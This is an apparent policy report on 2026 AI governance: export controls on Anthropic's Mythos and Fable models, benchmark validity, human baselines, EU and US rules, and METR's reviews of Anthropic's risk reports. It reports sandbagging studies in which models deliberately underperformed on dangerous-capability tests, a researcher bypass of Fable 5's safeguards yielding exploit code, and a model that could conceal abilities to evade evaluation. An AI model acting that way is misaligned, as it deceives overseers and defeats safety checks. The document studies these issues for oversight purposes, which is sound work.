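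Mozilla's experience is better evidence of an improvement. While testing Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model discovered no new classes of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits. Its main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

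| Claim about Mythos Preview | Evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| It found thousands of serious flaws | Real software | Security firms checked 1,752 of those in open-source projects |
| It could take over a simulated company network | Simulation | The AI Security Institute ran the test |
| It was seven months ahead of the trend | About fifteen benchmarks | Epoch AI did the calculation, using published scores |
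| It surpassed all but the most skilled humans | Inference from real flaws | No direct comparison with people; Mozilla gave a similar opinion |

### Nine weeks from the claim to export controls

On June 2 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of cyber capability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorised a mandatory licensing requirement.

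A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for trusted partners working on defence. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models of this kind. It said it had since tested Fable 5's protections for thousands of hours with the US and UK governments and other outside groups, and that nobody had found a way to bypass them broadly.

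On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo, and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On June 26 it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (Washington Examiner) reported that more than 100 US institutions regained access. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result "a fragile truce".

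The claims led to policy much faster than in the ImageNet case, where twenty months passed between Microsoft's claim and the first White House report to use the human error rate, and that report placed no restrictions on anyone. In 2026, an executive order came eight weeks after Anthropic's first announcement, and a binding restriction followed ten days later, when the new models had been available for three days. Officials acted without waiting for the classified benchmarks, whose deadline was still seven weeks away.

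### The evidence officials gave

The letter contained very little about what the models could do. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain them, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Gizmodo reported that he did not mention cybersecurity. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner, another reason was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

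Anthropic's account centres on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

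If these tests are right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. The comparison that mattered was with other AI models, and human performance was hardly relevant. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and was losing business while the models were offline. The results also do not rule out the broader worry that a different bypass might release the underlying model's full abilities, and Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually.

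In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that when Kessler was asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. No official cited a benchmark score, a human baseline or a particular flaw in any of these accounts.

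Anthropic's own claims may therefore have been the best public evidence for the restriction. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's fear about foreign intelligence services "a factual basis in public record". However, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using export control rules to restrict every foreign person in the world. The Commerce Department had also advised that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

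The restrictions may also have had a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported that some observers suspected the government was singling the company out. Outsiders cannot rule this out while the government's evaluation remains unpublished. The government's decision to lift the restrictions does not settle the question either. Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but led to more refusals of harmless requests, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not clear which changes had persuaded officials.

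### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on June 26, the day the controls on Mythos 5 were partly lifted. It said the government had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI's agreement was hardly voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic.

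The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, had already reached a similar view in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Kessler's testimony supports this view. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A company can still refuse to take part, but it risks losing its product overnight.

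The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. It was still secret by October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators had written to the administration asking about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress.

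It is sensible to keep the test items classified, so that developers cannot train on them and attackers cannot learn from them. But the NSA could publish the kinds of ability it tests and the level that makes a model "covered" without revealing the items. Without that information, nobody outside the process can judge whether the threshold corresponds to a real danger or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

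### Finding flaws and fixing them

The official who spoke to Axios wanted the models locked down while the government strengthened its systems. Such a delay helps only if defenders repair their software before attackers get a comparable model. In May, repairs to open-source software were slow. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to developers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some developers had asked the company to send reports more slowly, and it still had 827 other confirmed serious flaws to report.

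The number of fixes was low partly because developers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But delay can be dangerous. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge security certificates and run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

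Companies repaired their own code faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general release. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to staffing, since open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. The 2,100 figure is not strictly comparable with the open-source total because it may include many minor flaws.

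Restricting one company's models also does little to limit abilities that other models share. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that the Amazon report described Fable 5 finding, and the June 12 letter covered neither model. The case for a restriction is stronger for writing exploits, where Epoch AI found Mythos Preview clearly ahead. Even that lead was probably a matter of months, and Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon.

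On October 6, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives security professionals who qualify access to its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block other users' requests.

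## Standards for human comparisons and for using evaluations in governance

When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it published no test results, so outsiders could not judge whether the evidence justified the decision. Researchers have proposed standards for such evidence, including how to test the people in a human baseline and what to report about them. These standards matter more now that laws and company policies depend on *capability evaluations*, tests of what a model can do, run to inform decisions about its release, safeguards or regulation.

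### What to report about the people

In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They used it to review 115 baselines and concluded that current methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between AI and people.

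Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, developers should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. If developers summarise the human scores using neither the average nor the method they used for the model's scores, they should explain why. Under a similar rule for speech recognition, IBM would have had to explain why it compared its system with the best of three transcribers.

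If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. This would also be useful in cybersecurity, where Anthropic claimed, without testing any people, that AI could surpass nearly all humans.

Reporting these details takes almost no effort, because whoever ran the test already knows them. Yet of the 49 reports with a human baseline in the *HumanVQA* audit, 47 gave a score and only one gave the screen resolution, which can matter when people answer questions about images.

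Running a better human baseline costs much more than full reporting, especially when each task takes a specialist several days. It is therefore reasonable to require full reporting every time, but a new baseline only when a decision depends on whether AI beats people. Many safety decisions don't depend on that comparison; for example, whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help depends on what novices achieve with it, not on whether the model outscores virologists.

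### Three questions and a science test

In their guide for policymakers, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest judging a claim about AI by asking what exactly is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the evidence supports the claim. The answers depend partly on whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstract quality, such as intelligence. For example, a high score on a standard mathematics test is good evidence that a model can replace a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

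For the third question, the guide lists five kinds of validity:

- **Content validity:** the test covers all the relevant cases.
- **Criterion validity:** its results agree with an established measure.
- **Construct validity:** it measures the intended ability.
- **External validity:** the results hold in other settings.
- **Consequential validity:** the people using the scores have considered the effects of doing so.

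The guide's worked example is GPQA, the science test on which experts score about 65%. The benchmark's creators also tested skilled people from other fields, who got 34% right, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would give 25%. A model that scores 80% has therefore beaten both groups, but this supports some claims much better than others:

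| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Judgement in the guide | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly supported | Guidance on how to interpret the scores |
| It can answer specialised questions across the sciences | Needs more evidence | Fields such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
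| It has general graduate-level reasoning ability | Largely unsupported | Logic puzzles, philosophical problems and comparison with real graduate exams |

These ratings are the researchers' own, and other experts might judge differently. A claim may be true even if GPQA does not support it. The guide recommends requiring developers to state which claims their evaluations support, and why, before their AI systems are used in critical fields such as healthcare. A hospital could then see, for example, that a vendor had tested its system only on exam questions.

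### Flawed tests and the interests behind them

Eriksson and colleagues grouped the criticisms in about 100 studies of benchmarks into nine issues, some of which lead to inflated scores. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems posted on a programming contest website before September 5, 2021, but none of those added later, which strongly suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones. In another study, only four of 24 leading language benchmarks came with the scripts needed to reproduce their results, so outsiders often cannot check them.

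A score can also be too low because of *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, for instance to avoid regulation. In 2024, researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while still performing well on harmless tests. For a regulator, a score that is too low on a dangerous ability is more worrying than an inflated one, because a low score is the usual evidence that a model is safe.

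*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that benchmark records bring prestige and public trust to the companies that can afford to win them, while smaller laboratories fall behind, and that the tests mostly reflect the priorities of elite Western institutions. It calls this a structural injustice, the philosopher Iris Marion Young's term for harm that results from many people's normal and individually defensible behaviour.

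One of Branford and Kraft's examples is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. OpenAI paid for its creation, but the two organisations kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model and promoted it with its FrontierMath score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This is a good reason to ask who paid for a benchmark and who had access to the answers, but it does not show that the score was false. Branford and Kraft also want readers to be sceptical of claims about human-like reasoning, because the companies that make these claims profit from them. The profit motive justifies checking the claims, but some have since passed very demanding checks, as with the computer-checked proofs of 2026.

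*The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes requiring companies to disclose details of any benchmark they use to show that they comply with regulations: the mix of easy and hard questions, any checks for contamination, the qualifications and pay of the people who wrote the hardest questions, and the date of the last major update. The questions themselves could stay secret.

### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Benchmarks can help identify these models, although the law also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies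 with the most advanced models.

According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these companies test their own models and must submit a safety report before release. They must also use independent evaluators, with two exceptions described in the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, so scores can help lift requirements as well as trigger them. A model that concealed its abilities could look similar to a weaker, safer model and avoid the independent tests that might have revealed those abilities.

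California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets no benchmark score. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and then follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach, but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of the 15 days allowed under SB 53.

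| Rules | Can a test score trigger a duty? | Who runs the tests? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, though computing power is the simpler trigger | The company, plus outside evaluators unless exempt | Regulators get a full report, and the public sometimes gets a summary |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only through thresholds the company sets | The company | The public can read the framework and summaries of results |
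| Company frameworks | Yes, at thresholds the company sets | The company | Mostly by invitation |

The state laws enforce a company's own promises, which gives the company a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a dispute over this between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin criticised Anthropic for adding to its main safety policy a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that had no binding rules for models used only inside the company. He also objected that the main policy no longer committed Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei said the company needed the flexibility and had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

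When a test result leads to safeguards, somebody still has to check that they work. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters did not cover contractor chats until April 2026. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's own risk report.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

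That document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and also assessed the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It argued first that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and then that severe, undetected misalignment was unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

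In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of their training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

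This makes the estimate of capability extremely important. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough capability to cause one, and safeguards that fail. If the evidence cannot show that the chance of either misalignment or failed safeguards is below 50%, and there is a 1% chance that the model is capable enough, the risk is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.25%

If the next model has a 20% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 5%, even though its training and safeguards are just as good. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it expects.

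METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In its March 2026 review of Opus 4.6, METR based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about common problems, but it provides little information about rare disasters or a more capable successor.

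By then, Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate research were saturated. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's conclusion that Opus 4.6 could not do so rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Such a small sample can miss a minority view. If 17% of all staff believed that the model could do the work, 16 people chosen at random would all say no about one time in twenty. METR's May 2026 summary added that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied partly on its own tests and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

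Outside reviewers can also notice when a public summary leaves out a close call. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by July.

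The terms of these reviews limit how much they can establish. For the October misalignment review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not block or redact anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto right weakens this kind of review, because the public never sees the reviews a company blocks.

According to the journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in mid-October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. METR could then state its main conclusions freely in November, but Anthropic still removed most of the evidence behind them.

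Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing evidence. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and independent scientists could judge the investigators as well as the companies. She accepts that trade secrets will prevent full disclosure. Even partial disclosure would have helped in August, when readers could have seen how close the threshold was if the central estimate had been published.

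### Does asking for better evidence delay action?

The main objection to these standards is that good evidence takes time to gather, and a dangerous model may be in use before the evidence is ready. For example, the trial with novices in a Boston laboratory ran in the summer of 2025, but its results did not appear until February 2026. AI companies released several new models in the meantime.

How much evidence officials need depends on what they are deciding. A simple rule is to act when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss the action would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose that misuse of a new model could cause $10 billion of damage over the next five years, and that officials put the probability at 2%. The expected loss is $200 million. If each of the following steps would prevent all the damage, they are worth taking at very different probabilities:

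| Step | Cost | Minimum probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of users | $20 million | 0.2% |
| A five-year ban that nobody can lift | $2 billion | 20% |
| The same ban, lifted after three months if a trial shows that the model is safe | $100 million if safe, $2 billion if dangerous | 1.2% |

At 2%, officials should choose the monitoring, which prevents the same damage for the least money. If monitoring were impossible, the permanent ban would still cost ten times the expected loss, but the reversible ban would be worthwhile. Its expected cost is

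0.98 × $100 million + 0.02 × $2 billion = $138 million

This assumes that the trial always gives the right answer. An unreliable trial would make the reversible ban less attractive.

Suppose the model gets a high score on a written test, and that dangerous models are five times as likely as safe ones to do so. The odds of danger rise from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9%, which is still too low to justify the permanent ban. If a field trial independently provides equally strong evidence, the odds become 50:98, or about 34%, and the permanent ban is justified if no milder measure would work. But if nearly every new model gets a high score on the written test, the score is hardly evidence of danger.

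If the danger is constant over five years, leaving the model unrestricted during the three-month trial adds about $10 million to the expected damage, since three months is a twentieth of that period. That is small compared with the $2 billion cost of a mistaken ban, which the trial could help avoid. The objection about delay is much stronger when most of the danger comes early, as it may with software flaws that attackers can exploit before developers repair them. In that case officials should take the cheap step immediately and run the trial at the same time.

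The result of this calculation depends on the assumed loss and probability. If the possible damage were $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the permanent ban would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%. Officials can therefore justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough disaster, or reject almost any by dismissing the worst case. Publishing these assumptions would at least let others challenge them. Officials should also set an end date for any temporary restriction, because its costs will add up if nobody reviews it.

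### When no human can judge

The standards for human baselines also depend on somebody being able to recognise a right answer. Nobody can do this reliably once AI systems surpass the best judges, as in Manheim's chess example. Chess programs can still be compared by playing each other. Under the Elo formula, a program rated 800 points above the best human should score 99% against that player, and one rated 1,200 points above should score 99.9%. A hundred games against the human would barely distinguish the two programs, but in games against each other the stronger one should score about 91%.

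Most work has no such contest between AI systems and people. Accident records can show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, but because the cars obey speed limits, the records don't show whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. Manheim points out that in medicine, an AI system might recommend a treatment that doctors think is harmful but that would work better than theirs. The doctors would reject it, so nobody would find out that the system was right.

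Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof or a software exploit. Testers can also plant flaws in a program and count how many a model finds, or follow patients for years to see whose diagnosis was right. These methods are less helpful for judging a research plan or an economic policy, whose results may take decades to appear and have many causes.

Safety decisions pose a further difficulty because they often depend on what a model cannot do, which is much harder to establish by testing than what it can do. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or that the model was sandbagging. METR's agreement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low depended on limits to what the models could do. As models improve, it will become harder to argue that such limits keep the risk low, and developers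 will need much stronger evidence about alignment and safeguards than METR found in the August report.
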